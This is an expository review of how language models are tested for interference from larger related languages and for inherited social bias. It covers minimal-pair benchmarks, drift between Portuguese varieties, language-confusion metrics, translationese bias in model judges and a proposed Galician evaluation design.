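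The Ukrainian study shows that models can do well on agreement but much worse on other parts of the language. Russian is closely related to Ukrainian, and some of the pairs contrast a Ukrainian phrase with one copied from Russian, such as *protiahom misiatsia* ("during the month") with *na protiazi misiatsia*. The models averaged 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but 77.3% on these pairs. They did worst on the vocative, the form Ukrainian uses to address someone. To call a man named Oleh, a speaker says *Olezhe*, but the models usually gave the plain name a higher probability. Their average score on the vocative was 15.3%, which rose to 32.3% after correcting for length, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

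Russian influence can't explain all of this. English also uses the plain name, and the models most often failed on Russian-style phrases that are now more common in everyday Ukrainian than the standard ones. Babarytskyi and colleagues also compared two models that had been trained further on Ukrainian with the exact models they started from. Nearly all the improvement was in the vocative and the copied phrases, while agreement didn't change. A developer who tracked only agreement would have concluded that the extra training hadn't improved grammar.

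### CALQUE: copying English in six languages

The largest test of copied structures is CALQUE, which Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe in *I play of the cello*. It covers English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. For each meaning, the team wrote four sentences: the native form in each of two languages, and a copy of each form in the other language. For example, *Je joue le violoncelle* copies the English structure into French, and "I play of the cello" copies the French structure into English.

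To find suitable structures, the researchers looked at errors by English speakers learning the other six languages. They settled on three groups:

- Body parts, as in "I brushed my teeth".
- Everyday activities, as in "I play the cello" or "I washed the dishes".
- The senses, as in "The food smelled of garlic", which in Swedish is *Maten luktade vitlök*, literally "the food smelled garlic".

They wrote sentences for 58 meanings by hand, then used GPT-5.1 to help expand the set to 669. The model often failed to produce the copies they wanted, so they corrected many sentences before native speakers finalised them. Native speakers then marked whether they preferred the native form strongly, weakly or not at all, or whether the two sentences meant different things. The team kept only pairs where speakers preferred the native form, even weakly. That left 5,583 pairs: 1,660 in English, 2,671 that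 test English copies in the other languages, and 1,252 for a separate experiment in Japanese.

The researchers tested 39 models, 28 of them trained mainly on English and 11 with more emphasis on another language. The table gives failure rates for four models before any instruction training. Swallow and Chinese Llama 2 both started from Meta's Llama 2 13B, with further pre-training on Japanese and Chinese respectively.

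| Language | Pairs | Weak preference only (%) | Gemma 4 31B | EuroLLM 22B | Swallow 13B | Chinese Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,660 | 14 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 423 | 43 | 37.8 | 45.9 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Swedish | 440 | 40 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| French | 523 | 25 | 18.7 | 21.8 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
| Portuguese | 446 | 42 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| Japanese | 519 | 44 | 45.9 | 51.1 | 37.8 | 63.6 |
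| Chinese | 320 | 46 | 36.5 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 41.2 |

The models rarely scored sentences like "I play of the cello" above normal English, but in other languages they often scored English-style sentences above the native forms. All 28 English-centred models scored the Swedish *Jag dislokerade min axel* ("I dislocated my shoulder") above the native *Axeln gick ur led på mig*, literally "the shoulder went out of joint on me".

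German and Swedish are close relatives of English. French and Portuguese are much more distant relatives, and Chinese and Japanese are unrelated to it. The failure rates don't follow that order. French has by far the lowest rates, and Swedish has rates close to those of Japanese for the two general models. But the structures tested differ by language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness. Also, none of these languages is as close to English as Faroese is to Danish.

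Part of the gap between English and the other languages comes from how the team built the test. Speakers only weakly preferred one sentence in 14% of the English pairs, but in 40% to 46% of the pairs in most other languages. A model that "fails" such a pair may have favored a sentence many people would say. One German example contrasts *Ich habe Zähne geputzt* ("I brushed teeth") with *Ich habe meine Zähne geputzt* ("I brushed my teeth"). Both annotators preferred the first only weakly, and the common wording *Ich habe mir die Zähne geputzt* isn't in the pair. The gap remains when the team counts only strong preferences, so weak pairs don't explain all of it.

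The researchers used a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, to decide which learner errors to inspect, and skipped patterns it always got right. They chose the final structures on other grounds, but the search still favoured structures that are hard for models in languages other than English. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often a model would make mistakes in ordinary text.

The two adapted Llama models offer a better comparison because they share a starting point. Swallow failed 37.8% of the Japanese pairs, the lowest rate of any model, while Chinese Llama 2 failed 63.6%. On the Chinese pairs, Chinese Llama 2 failed less often than Swallow. Training on text in the target language reduces the problem, but Swallow, which was adapted to Japanese, still gave English-style Japanese the higher score in more than a third of the Japanese pairs.

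### Is English the cause?

A model might fail on any odd sentence because it is bad at Japanese, so Nakai and colleagues also wrote Japanese sentences that copy German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese structures. They matched the meanings and used only pairs where the annotator strongly preferred the native Japanese. If English had no special influence, the models should reject all the copies about equally easily. But the models separated the native Japanese from the English copies less clearly than from the others, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

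This is the best evidence in the study that English itself has an effect, but it has weaknesses. GPT-5.1 helped draft many of the English copies, while the team wrote the others entirely by hand, and machine-written sentences may be easier for other models to predict. One person annotated the whole Japanese control. When a second speaker judged 50 of its pairs, the two agreed 70% of the time on whether the native form was better at all and 86% of the time on which preferences were strong.

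Translated text is another possible cause. Japanese websites contain a lot of text translated from English and much less from Swedish, so a model could learn English-style Japanese from the Japanese part of its training data. Nakai and colleagues did not separate this from the effect of training on English text. The distinction matters to developers because cleaner target-language data would fix the first problem, while the second would need a different source language.

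Larger models weren't much better. EuroLLM failed 45.4% of German pairs with 1.7 billion parameters and 45.9% with 22 billion. A statistical analysis of four model families found that size had little to do with the margin between the native form and the copy, and that the strength of the speakers' preference mattered more. MultiBLiMP scores, by contrast, rise with size, from an average of 86.9% for the 8B version of Llama 3 to 90.2% for the 70B version. The same CALQUE pairs also tended to be difficult for the different English-centred models, which suggests that similar training data matters more than scale.

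### Problems with the scores

Some failures may come from SLOR, because it divides by sentence length. Tjuatja and colleagues found that this tends to help longer sentences. All 28 English-centred models failed the pair for "I scratched my back", in which the English copy, *Watashi wa watashi no senaka o kaita*, is more than twice as long as the native Japanese, *Senaka o kaita*. The team that tested the models repeated its main analyses with the average log probability per token and got similar results, but that score also divides by length.

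It is safer to run the test before instruction tuning. Gemma 4 12B failed 6.2% of the English pairs before tuning and 52.8% afterwards. Training the model to answer requests probably made its probabilities unreliable for sentences with no request before them, and almost certainly didn't erase its English.

Even a valid score doesn't predict exactly what a model will write. Suppose that after *Je joue*, in a context about instruments, a model gives *du* a probability of 30% and *le* 20%. It would probably pass the pair, but if it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will write *le* twice for every three times it writes *du*. Another model might fail the pair but usually write *Je fais du violoncelle* instead, which is also correct French.

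### A design for Galician built from Spanish

None of the studies described so far compares models that differ only in their source language to see whether each one copies its source's grammar. Galician would be a good language to test first, because it is close to both Spanish and Portuguese, which differ from each other in ways the comparison could use.

| Meaning | Galician | Copy of Spanish | Spanish |
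|---|---|---|---|
| I'm going to eat | *Vou comer* | *Vou a comer* | *Voy a comer* |
| My house is big | *A miña casa é grande* | *Miña casa é grande* | *Mi casa es grande* |
| My name is Ana | *Chámome Ana* | *Me chamo Ana* | *Me llamo Ana* |

1. Write about 300 pairs for each contrast, with varied words and subjects. For every pair, add a third sentence with an error that doesn't come from Spanish, such as *Vou de comer*. This shows whether a model has trouble with Spanish copies in particular or with Galician in general.

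2. Ask several native speakers to judge the sentences blind, and keep every individual judgement. Most Galician speakers also know Spanish and may accept some copies, so decide in advance whether the test follows the Academy's standard or everyday usage. Don't leave the judging to a language model. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this shortcut on English and Quebec French pairs, and its title gives the result.

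3. Train and repeat the runs as in a trial of source languages, with Spanish, European Portuguese and extra English as the sources, followed by the same Galician text. Use one tokeniser throughout. Choose an English starting model with public training data, and check how much Spanish it has already seen.

Portuguese is the most informative control because it follows the Galician pattern in all three rows: *Vou comer*, *A minha casa é grande*, *Chamo-me Ana*. An English control alone could hide the influence of Spanish because "my house", like *mi casa*, has no article. Using the same Galician text for every model also controls for translated or Spanish-influenced sentences in it.

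4. Score the models before instruction tuning and compare failure rates for each contrast. These invented results are for *Vou comer*:

   | Source before Galician | Fails against the Spanish copy | Fails against the other error |
   |---|---|---|
   | Spanish | 24% | 5% |
   | European Portuguese | 11% | 5% |
   | English | 16% | 8% |

The Spanish-built model fails 13 points more often than the Portuguese-built one, but only when the wrong sentence copies Spanish, as we would expect from interference. The Portuguese-built model's remaining 11% error rate must have another cause, such as *vou a comer* in the Galician training text.

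5. Check whether chance could explain the gap. McNemar's test, which Babarytskyi and colleagues used, looks only at pairs that one model fails and the other passes. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the Spanish-built model alone fails 54 of the 300 pairs and the Portuguese-built one alone fails 15. The result is 38² ÷ 69, or about 20.9. This covers only the choice of sentences, so the gap should also appear in every repeated run.

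6. Compare the size of the SLOR margins as well as the failure rates. With a shared tokeniser, the frequency term for a given sentence is identical in every model, so it disappears when the developer subtracts one model's margin from another's. The dispute over how much to correct for frequency then no longer affects the comparison.

7. Give each model the beginnings of texts that call for these structures, let it continue them, and have speakers count the native forms and the copies. If the Spanish-built model fails many pairs but hardly ever writes *vou a comer*, that contrast is a low priority for correction.

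## Testing generated text for drift towards the larger language

A Galician model could pass nearly every sentence-pair test and still drift into Spanish in the third paragraph of a letter. To catch this, a developer has to prompt the model to write about things the two languages express differently, then work out which language each choice of wording belongs to.

The first prompts should use only words and constructions common to both languages, such as Galician and Spanish, to show what the model writes by default. If a question contains a Spanish word, a model that answers in Spanish may only be copying the user. Adding "answer in Galician" tests how well the model follows a request for the target language, and a conversation of several turns tests whether it keeps doing so.

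### European and Brazilian Portuguese

In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for Portuguese. European Portuguese has plenty of text, so it is not low-resource in the usual sense. But web collections hold far more text from Brazil, and most developers treat the two varieties as one language.

Two linguists wrote 74 conversations with 203 user messages. Most conversations have two or three messages, and none has more than six. They cover everyday subjects such as transport and shopping, where the varieties often differ. In one, the user's car is at the garage and they ask how else to travel. A natural answer mentions buses, which are *autocarros* in Portugal and *ônibus* in Brazil. Later messages don't depend on a particular answer, so every model gets the same ones.

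Complete neutrality is difficult. That conversation begins with *O meu carro* ("my car"), where the article *o* is standard in Portugal but optional in Brazil. If this affected the models, it would have nudged them towards European Portuguese.

Each model went through the conversations three times: once with no variety mentioned, once with Brazilian Portuguese requested in the first message, and once with European Portuguese requested instead. The answers were scored for variety, not quality, from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

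The team scored answers with two small classifiers and a model judge, Gemini-3-Flash, whose instructions listed 11 kinds of difference, including pronoun placement, spelling and vocabulary. To check these scorers, two experts rated 200 answers from 12 models on a scale of 0 to 10. The table covers the 88.5% of answers that were valid. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

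| Comparison | Weighted kappa | Average difference (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.69 | 2.07 |
| PeroVaz classifier with the experts | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| PtBrVId classifier with the experts | 0.57 | 2.66 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the experts | 0.81 | 1.58 |

The judge agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. That doesn't make it better than an expert, since an average of two people's ratings is easier to match than either person's own. The judge is accurate enough to compare models whose average scores are far apart. The score of a single answer is much less reliable, because an error of 1.58 on the experts' scale is about 16 points out of 100.

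These are the judge's scores for some of the 20 models:

| Model | No request | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gervásio-8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

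Gervásio-8B's developers fine-tuned it for European Portuguese, but it wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese unless asked for the European variety. Its scores are almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B's. If Gervásio was built from that model, this might suggest that the fine-tuning had no effect. Ferreira and colleagues describe it only as a Llama model, though, so the comparison may not isolate the fine-tuning.

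AMALIA, whose developers used European Portuguese in both pre-training and fine-tuning, was the only model that all three scorers placed clearly on the European side by default. The team infers that pre-training data and model size matter a great deal, which is plausible, but AMALIA and Gervásio also differ in other ways. AMALIA did worst at Brazilian Portuguese, scoring 34.8 when asked for it.

A model may drift towards the larger language by default but still be able to write the smaller one when asked. Sabiá-4, a model made for Brazil, scored 8.1 with no request and 87.2 when asked for European Portuguese, so a standing instruction would fix most of its drift. An instruction isn't enough for Qwen3-8B, which reached only 32.7 when asked. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did much better, and Gemini-3-Flash followed requests for either variety almost perfectly. None of these models is among the leaders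 at the end of 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

Scores near the middle are hard to interpret. A model would score 50 if it wrote half its answers in pure European Portuguese and half in pure Brazilian Portuguese, or if it mixed the two in every sentence. A user in Lisbon would not want either result, though Ferreira and colleagues call scores such as Gemma-4-31B's "more balanced". Reporting the distribution of scores for individual answers would distinguish the two cases.

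Gemini-3-Flash also judged its own answers, which could have skewed its scores. But when the team used the open-weight Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead, the models ranked in nearly the same order, and Gemini's score with no request was 61.2 instead of 63.7. The two judges could make the same errors, but the PtBrVId classifier gave Gemini a similar score, 63.1.

### Drift over a conversation and hybrid answers

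The request for European Portuguese appeared only in the first message. Over the first three turns, models whose answers were strongly European at first mostly stayed that way, though Llama was an exception. Models whose answers were less European at first drifted towards Brazilian. The scores barely changed when the first message requested Brazilian Portuguese or made no request.

The drift may happen because the request loses influence as the conversation grows, or because Brazilian words in the model's earlier answers make more of them likely. A developer could test this by repeating the request in every message. If the drift continued, the earlier answers would be the more likely cause. Only eight of the 74 conversations have more than three user messages, so P3B3 can't show what happens over a long exchange.

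Experts also read a sample of answers to the European request. The weaker models used Brazilian words such as *geladeira* ("fridge") and *ônibus* ("bus"), addressed the user as *você*, and put pronouns before verbs. They also used the Brazilian gerund, as in *estou fazendo* ("I am doing"), where speakers in Portugal usually say *estou a fazer*. Some answers combined Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A checker that looked only for European words like *autocarro* ("bus") could pass them, so vocabulary and grammar need separate scores.

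### Smaller languages beside a larger relative

The evidence from smaller languages is less detailed. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *INDICGENBENCH*, tested models on 29 languages of India and its neighbours. For each of five languages, native speakers then read 20 summaries of English articles and 20 translations produced by the best model, Google's PaLM-2-L.

Three of the five languages, Awadhi, Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi, are related to Hindi and use the same script. In all three, the readers found Hindi words and wrongly inflected main verbs. The team gives no error rate, so the results show that a 2023 model made these errors but not how often.

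Hindi also helped PaLM-2-L. With one example summary in the prompt, the average score for the 13 languages with the least text was 0.6 when the example was in English, 13.8 when it was in Hindi and 17.5 when it was in the language itself. But this score counts matching character sequences, so it gives partial credit for similar words, as it would for Danish *ikke* in place of Faroese *ikki*. Some of the gain could therefore come from output that was closer to Hindi than it should have been.

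In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had six models play a game in which players question each other to find the one who hasn't been told a secret place or dish. The game produces a lot of free conversation, and the instructions for the Arabic games asked for Egyptian Arabic. A dialect classifier labelled about 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output and 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's as Egyptian. The share was below 13% for the four smaller models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. When the same models played in Indonesian and Chinese, nearly all their output was in the right language.

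A manual check of some games supported the main finding, but the exact percentages depend on the classifier. It labelled 20% to 35% of the smaller models' output as Omani Arabic, although nobody had requested that dialect. The classifier may have mislabelled text that mixed standard and dialect forms. It also labelled some Gemini output as Sudanese, a dialect that overlaps with Egyptian.

*NorEval* (2025), a set of tests for Norwegian, covers both Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. After several instruction-tuned models did unexpectedly badly, researchers read 100 of their answers and found the wrong language in 23%. The models had switched to English, Swedish, Danish or a mixture. The rate was 40% for completing Bokmål idioms and 12% for translating English into Nynorsk, but each figure comes from only 25 answers. The published counts don't separate English from the Scandinavian languages,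 so it's unclear how much of the switching was towards closely related languages.

Models tended to answer questions better in Bokmål than in Nynorsk on three of the five tests that allow the comparison, and better in Nynorsk on the other two. None of these tests counts Bokmål forms inside Nynorsk text. A prompt in *NorEval* shows what such a count would involve. "Give a brief summary of the following text" is *Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst* in Bokmål and *Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst* in Nynorsk. Five of the seven words differ, and a model could get any one of them wrong while getting the others right. The count would also need to allow for variation within Nynorsk, which accepts *gi* as well as *gje*.

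### Why a standard language check can miss this

The Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tests whether models answer in the right language. It covers 15 distinct languages, including Arabic, German and Korean. An automatic identifier checks each line of more than four words, and a separate rule looks for stray foreign words. The two main scores are

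line pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line ÷ all answers

word pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line and no flagged word ÷ answers with no wrong-language line.

For languages in Latin script, the second rule flags only words with characters from outside the script, so it would catch a Chinese character in a German answer but not a Danish word in a Faroese one. For most languages in other scripts, it checks only for common English words, so it would miss a Hindi word in an Awadhi answer.

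Suppose a developer applies these rules to 100 answers that should be in Faroese. Two are entirely in Danish, and 60 of the others contain a few Danish words. If the identifier classifies the mixed lines as Faroese, the line pass rate is 98% and the word pass rate is 100%, even though 62 answers contain Danish.

This conclusion follows from how the rules work. Marchisio and colleagues designed them for clear switches between languages and did not test them on closely related ones. The benchmark also uses single questions, so it can't measure drift over a conversation. In P3B3, most models answered in Portuguese 99% of the time, but most of those answers leaned towards Brazilian Portuguese, which a language check can miss.

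The identifier can also make a correct answer look wrong. GPT-4o's line pass rate averaged 98.9% when it answered in the user's language, but was 94% for Indonesian, and other strong models also did relatively badly there. The identifier may have mistaken some Indonesian for Malay, a close relative. Wibowo and colleagues used the same type of identifier, and Malay was its second most common label for every model's Indonesian.

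For relatives, it is more informative to count only the places where the languages differ:

drift rate = source-language forms ÷ (source-language forms + target-language forms).

If a Faroese model writes *ikki* 188 times and *ikke* 12 times, its drift rate for that word is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. The developer can calculate the same rate for verb endings and word order, then compare it with the rates in the training text and in a control model's output.

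The test should also use the settings that users will get, because settings can affect drift. A model's *temperature*, for example, controls how often it chooses less likely words. When Marchisio and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in the model Command R, the average word pass rate for six languages in non-Latin scripts fell from 97.2% to 86.5%. P3B3 always took the most likely token, so a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature could drift more than its score suggests.

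### Measuring an accent in vocabulary and syntax

Text with no foreign words can still sound foreign because it uses some words and structures too often. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) measured this by having models describe 3,722 subjects from Wikipedia in English, French and Chinese, then comparing the collected descriptions in each language with ones written by people.

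For vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of words in human text, Q the distribution in model text and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when the model uses every word as often as people do, and it rises as the word frequencies differ more.

For syntax, software turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and measured how similar the trees were. The score is

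average similarity within human text + average similarity within model text − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Even two samples of human text differ somewhat, so the team measured that as a baseline. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Language | Vocabulary: human baseline | Vocabulary: model | Syntax: human baseline | Syntax: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.07 | 26.79 | 3.53 | 16.80 |
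| French | 24.25 | 31.52 | 3.22 | 11.27 |
| Chinese | 25.91 | 33.29 | 2.93 | 10.32 |

The vocabulary gap was larger in French and Chinese than in English. But the model's syntax was far from human text even in English, so a high score doesn't by itself mean an English accent. Better evidence comes from particular patterns, which the team counted per 40,000 sequences of words:

| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama-3.1 in Chinese |
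|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective + "and" + adjective | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun + auxiliary + verb, as in "it was built" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition + determiner + noun + preposition | 300 | 3 | 22 |

In each case, the model's Chinese falls between human Chinese and human English. English-centred training or Chinese training text translated from English could cause this. The Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, were no more natural in Chinese than Llama-3.1. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen was trained on machine-written text.

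A few wrong words hardly affect these scores, which is a practical problem for sister languages. Suppose "not" makes up 1% of the words in Faroese text and a model uses Danish *ikke* for a fifth of them. With base-2 logarithms, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the vocabulary score, while the human baselines above are over 23. The syntax score is also unlikely to distinguish Danish from Faroese well, because the two languages have such similar sequences of word types.

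The method also needs a good parser and plenty of human text, which many small languages lack. Guo and colleagues argue that naturalness shouldn't yet be the priority for those languages, because their models still have more basic problems. But a model built from a closely related language may write fluently early on, and its remaining errors may be the ones that make its text sound foreign.

Guo and colleagues found that higher temperatures made vocabulary more natural, but Marchisio and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more wrong-language words. A developer who adjusts the temperature should therefore check both the naturalness of the vocabulary and the number of wrong-language words.

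### Real words with the wrong meaning

The phrase *un río largo* means "a wide river" in Galician but "a long river" in Spanish. If a model writing in Galician uses it in the Spanish sense, counting Spanish forms won't reveal the error, because every word is correct Galician.

Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, tested how often word meanings carry over in this way. They chose 100 English words with many meanings and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. Sixteen models then had to give five meanings for each translated word, with examples. A judge model, using dictionary entries, marked each meaning valid or invalid. One invalid use was French *cravate* ("necktie") for a rope, presumably because English "tie" covers both.

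On average, 20% of the meanings from the best model, Apertus-70B, were invalid, compared with 41% for the worst, Llama-3.1-8B. These rates don't measure how often the models misuse words in ordinary text, because many words don't have five meanings and the task forces even a good model to invent some. Rates were much higher in Spanish than in French, Italian or Portuguese, and gaps in the Spanish dictionary are one possible reason. The judge agreed with native speakers about 77% of the time.

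To test whether English was the cause, the team translated the Llama models' rejected meanings into English and found that about 70% were valid in an English dictionary. This fits English meanings having carried over, but the team had chosen English words with unusually many meanings, so some matches could be coincidence. Checking the same meanings in an unrelated language's dictionary would give a baseline for coincidental matches.

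Badanin and colleagues leave closely related languages to future work. A test for Galician could use false friends such as *largo* ("wide" in Galician, "long" in Spanish) in contexts that allow only one meaning. For example, the model would describe a river that is 300 kilometres from source to mouth but only five metres across, and a Galician speaker would check whether it called the river *longo* ("long") or *largo*.

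### When a model judge prefers translated text

In P3B3, the judge decided which language variety an answer was in. Developers more often ask a judge which of two answers is better, and in a small language the judge can favour the answer that has drifted towards the larger language.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave model judges pairs of texts in 30 languages, with 200 pairs per language. One text was by a human. The other was a version that software had translated into another language and back, which introduces translationese. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the team counted only consistent choices:

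bias = pairs in which the judge chose the machine version both times ÷ pairs in which it chose the same version both times.

If a judge is consistent on 150 of 200 pairs and chooses the machine version in 60 of those, its bias is 40%. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of text, but much more in languages with little text.

The judges tended to favour texts whose internal representations were closer to English and whose words were easier to predict from an English translation. These findings are correlations, and the study didn't test sister languages. Still, a judge that is much better at Danish than Faroese could rate Danish-sounding Faroese as more natural for similar reasons. A developer who used such a judge to choose a model would then be favouring models with more Danish interference in their Faroese.

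Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge to separate signs of translation from signs of quality. This reduced the bias by an average of 56% to 80% on three sets of texts compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it requires training data and access to the judge's weights.

A simpler precaution is to give the judge a narrower task. The developer can ask it to list every Danish word or construction in a Faroese text, instead of asking which text is better. The developer should then test the judge on human-written Faroese with known Danish errors added, counting how many it finds and how many correct words it wrongly flags. Testing the judge is worthwhile even in Norwegian, which has far more text than Faroese. In a check of 48 Norwegian pairs in *NorEval*, the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with people on only two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.

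### What to ask native speakers

Guo and colleagues asked annotators to rate the naturalness of single texts, but they found it difficult. One English-style sentence can seem fine, and the pattern becomes clear only when such sentences recur. Readers should therefore mark specific unnatural words and constructions, and the developer can add up the marks across many texts. For each mark, the reader should note what a speaker would normally write and whether the problem is vocabulary, grammar or meaning.

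Some of the texts should be written by humans, and the readers should not know which. If the readers mark Danish constructions in 4% of the human sentences and 10% of the model's, only the extra six percentage points need an explanation beyond ordinary Faroese usage. At least two people should read the same texts, since even the two Portuguese experts differed by about two points out of ten. The sample should include both opening answers and late turns of long conversations, because a model's Faroese may get worse as a conversation goes on.

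## Testing for inherited social and political bias

A model can write flawless Luxembourgish and still refer to a nurse as a woman by default, or explain pension rules as if the user lived in Germany. Tests of grammar and wording won't catch either problem. Developers need questions that reveal bias, and comparisons that show whether it came from the source language.

### Changing one word in a sentence

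The usual way to test for social prejudice is *counterfactual testing*. The developer writes a sentence about a person, makes a copy in which only the person's group is changed, and gives both to the model. Many tests use sentiment analysis, in which a model rates how positive or negative a text is. "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating" should get the same rating. Because only the pronoun differs, any gap between the ratings must come from it.

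A single pair could be a fluke, so developers fill templates with many emotion words and many words for each group, then take an average:

mean gap = sum of (score with group A − score with group B) ÷ number of pairs

Group A is the more privileged group, such as men or the ethnic majority. A positive result means the model rates the same sentences more negatively when they mention group B. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), a pair that scores 4 with "him" and 1 with "her" adds 3 to the sum.

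Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

| Model | What happens when the sentence mentions group B | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 scores fall by one point | 12 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.12 |
| Second | 3 scores fall from 5 to 1 | 3 × 4 ÷ 100 = 0.12 |
| Third | 20 scores fall by one point and 20 rise by one | (20 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0 |

The scale covers four points, so a gap of 0.12 is only 3% of its range, but the second model rates three glowing reviews as terrible because of who they mention. The third model has no mean gap, although it gives unequal scores in 40 of the 100 pairs. A developer should therefore also count how often each score changes to each other score.

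### Five languages and three ways to train

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) used this method in the first study of how transfer between languages affects social bias in sentiment analysis. The study covered Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English, and trained BERT-type models in three ways.

| Set-up | Plain text in pre-training | Product reviews in fine-tuning |
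|---|---|---|
| Single-language | Target language | Target language |
| Mixed | Many languages | Target language |
| Zero-shot | Many languages | English |

If the mixed model is more biased than the single-language one, the multilingual pre-training is the likely cause. If the zero-shot model is more biased than the mixed one, the English reviews are the likely cause. Bias varied a lot between equally accurate training runs, so the team trained each model five times and took the majority vote.

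All five languages had a gender test. The English test of racial bias compared African American and European American first names, and the Spanish one used first names associated with immigrants. The German and Japanese tests named groups directly, such as Koreans in Japan. Chinese had no test of racial bias.

| Language | Gender | Race or immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Almost no gap at first; a clear gap against men with multilingual pre-training | Little change |
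| Chinese | English reviews reversed the gap and made errors more extreme | Not tested |
| English | More bias with multilingual pre-training | Little change |
| German | Less bias with multilingual pre-training | Large rise with multilingual pre-training, partly undone by English reviews |
| Spanish | Less bias with multilingual pre-training | Rise, mainly from English reviews |

The worst case was German, where the mixed model often gave the lowest possible score to sentences that mentioned a minority. English reviews made this less common, but the zero-shot model still often switched from the highest score to the lowest. Across all the languages and set-ups, the average racial gap never disfavoured the majority, while the gender gaps favoured men in some cases and women in others.

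Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted the pattern for gender, because Spanish and German mark gender on many words, while Japanese, Chinese and English mark it on few. They expected mixing in other languages to give a model more information about gender than it gets from Japanese alone, but less than it gets from Spanish alone. The results fit this prediction, though five languages are a small sample. The rise in racial bias surprised them, since racial prejudices differ so much between countries. They suggest that German text may contain some of the same prejudices, for instance about Arabs, as the training text in other Western languages.

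The team concluded overall that transfer usually makes bias worse. The exceptions matter because a developer who tested a Spanish model only for gender bias would have concluded that transfer helps.

The experiment is weaker evidence that bias moves from one language to another. The multilingual models were larger than the single-language ones (179 million parameters against 110 million), had a vocabulary four times the size and were trained at a much higher learning rate. The zero-shot models were also trained on about ten times as many reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept that a side effect of multilingual training could explain the increase. They also didn't vary which languages went into pre-training, so the results can't show whether English or any other language was responsible.

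When the tests were repeated on distilled models, which are smaller and learn by imitating a larger one, the zero-shot models had less racial bias, but more gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese.

### Grammatical gender and shared word spaces

In an earlier study, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) examined gender bias in the embeddings themselves. They used a technique that trains embeddings separately for each language and then aligns them, so that "doctor" in English is close to *doctor* and *doctora* in Spanish. Alignment adjusts the embeddings to fit those of one reference language, usually English.

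The team took 257 pairs of job titles and measured how far each title was from words for its own gender:

bias = average of |distance from the male title to male words − distance from the female title to female words|

If *doctor* is 0.60 from words like *él* ("he") and *doctora* is 0.68 from words like *ella* ("she"), the pair contributes 0.08. The scores changed with the reference language:

| Language of the job titles | Before alignment | English as reference | Spanish | German | French |
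|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – |

Bias increased when English was the reference language, although the increases for German and French could be chance. It decreased with the other three reference languages. Zhao and colleagues link this to grammatical gender, which English lacks. But Turkish also lacks it, and aligning English to Turkish cut the English bias score to 0.059, the lowest of all. That score may mean little because the Turkish alignment was poor, with only 53% of test words matched to the right translation. Even so, English is the only language without grammatical gender that supports the explanation.

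Although Spanish and French are the most closely related languages here, French reduced the Spanish score about as much as German did.

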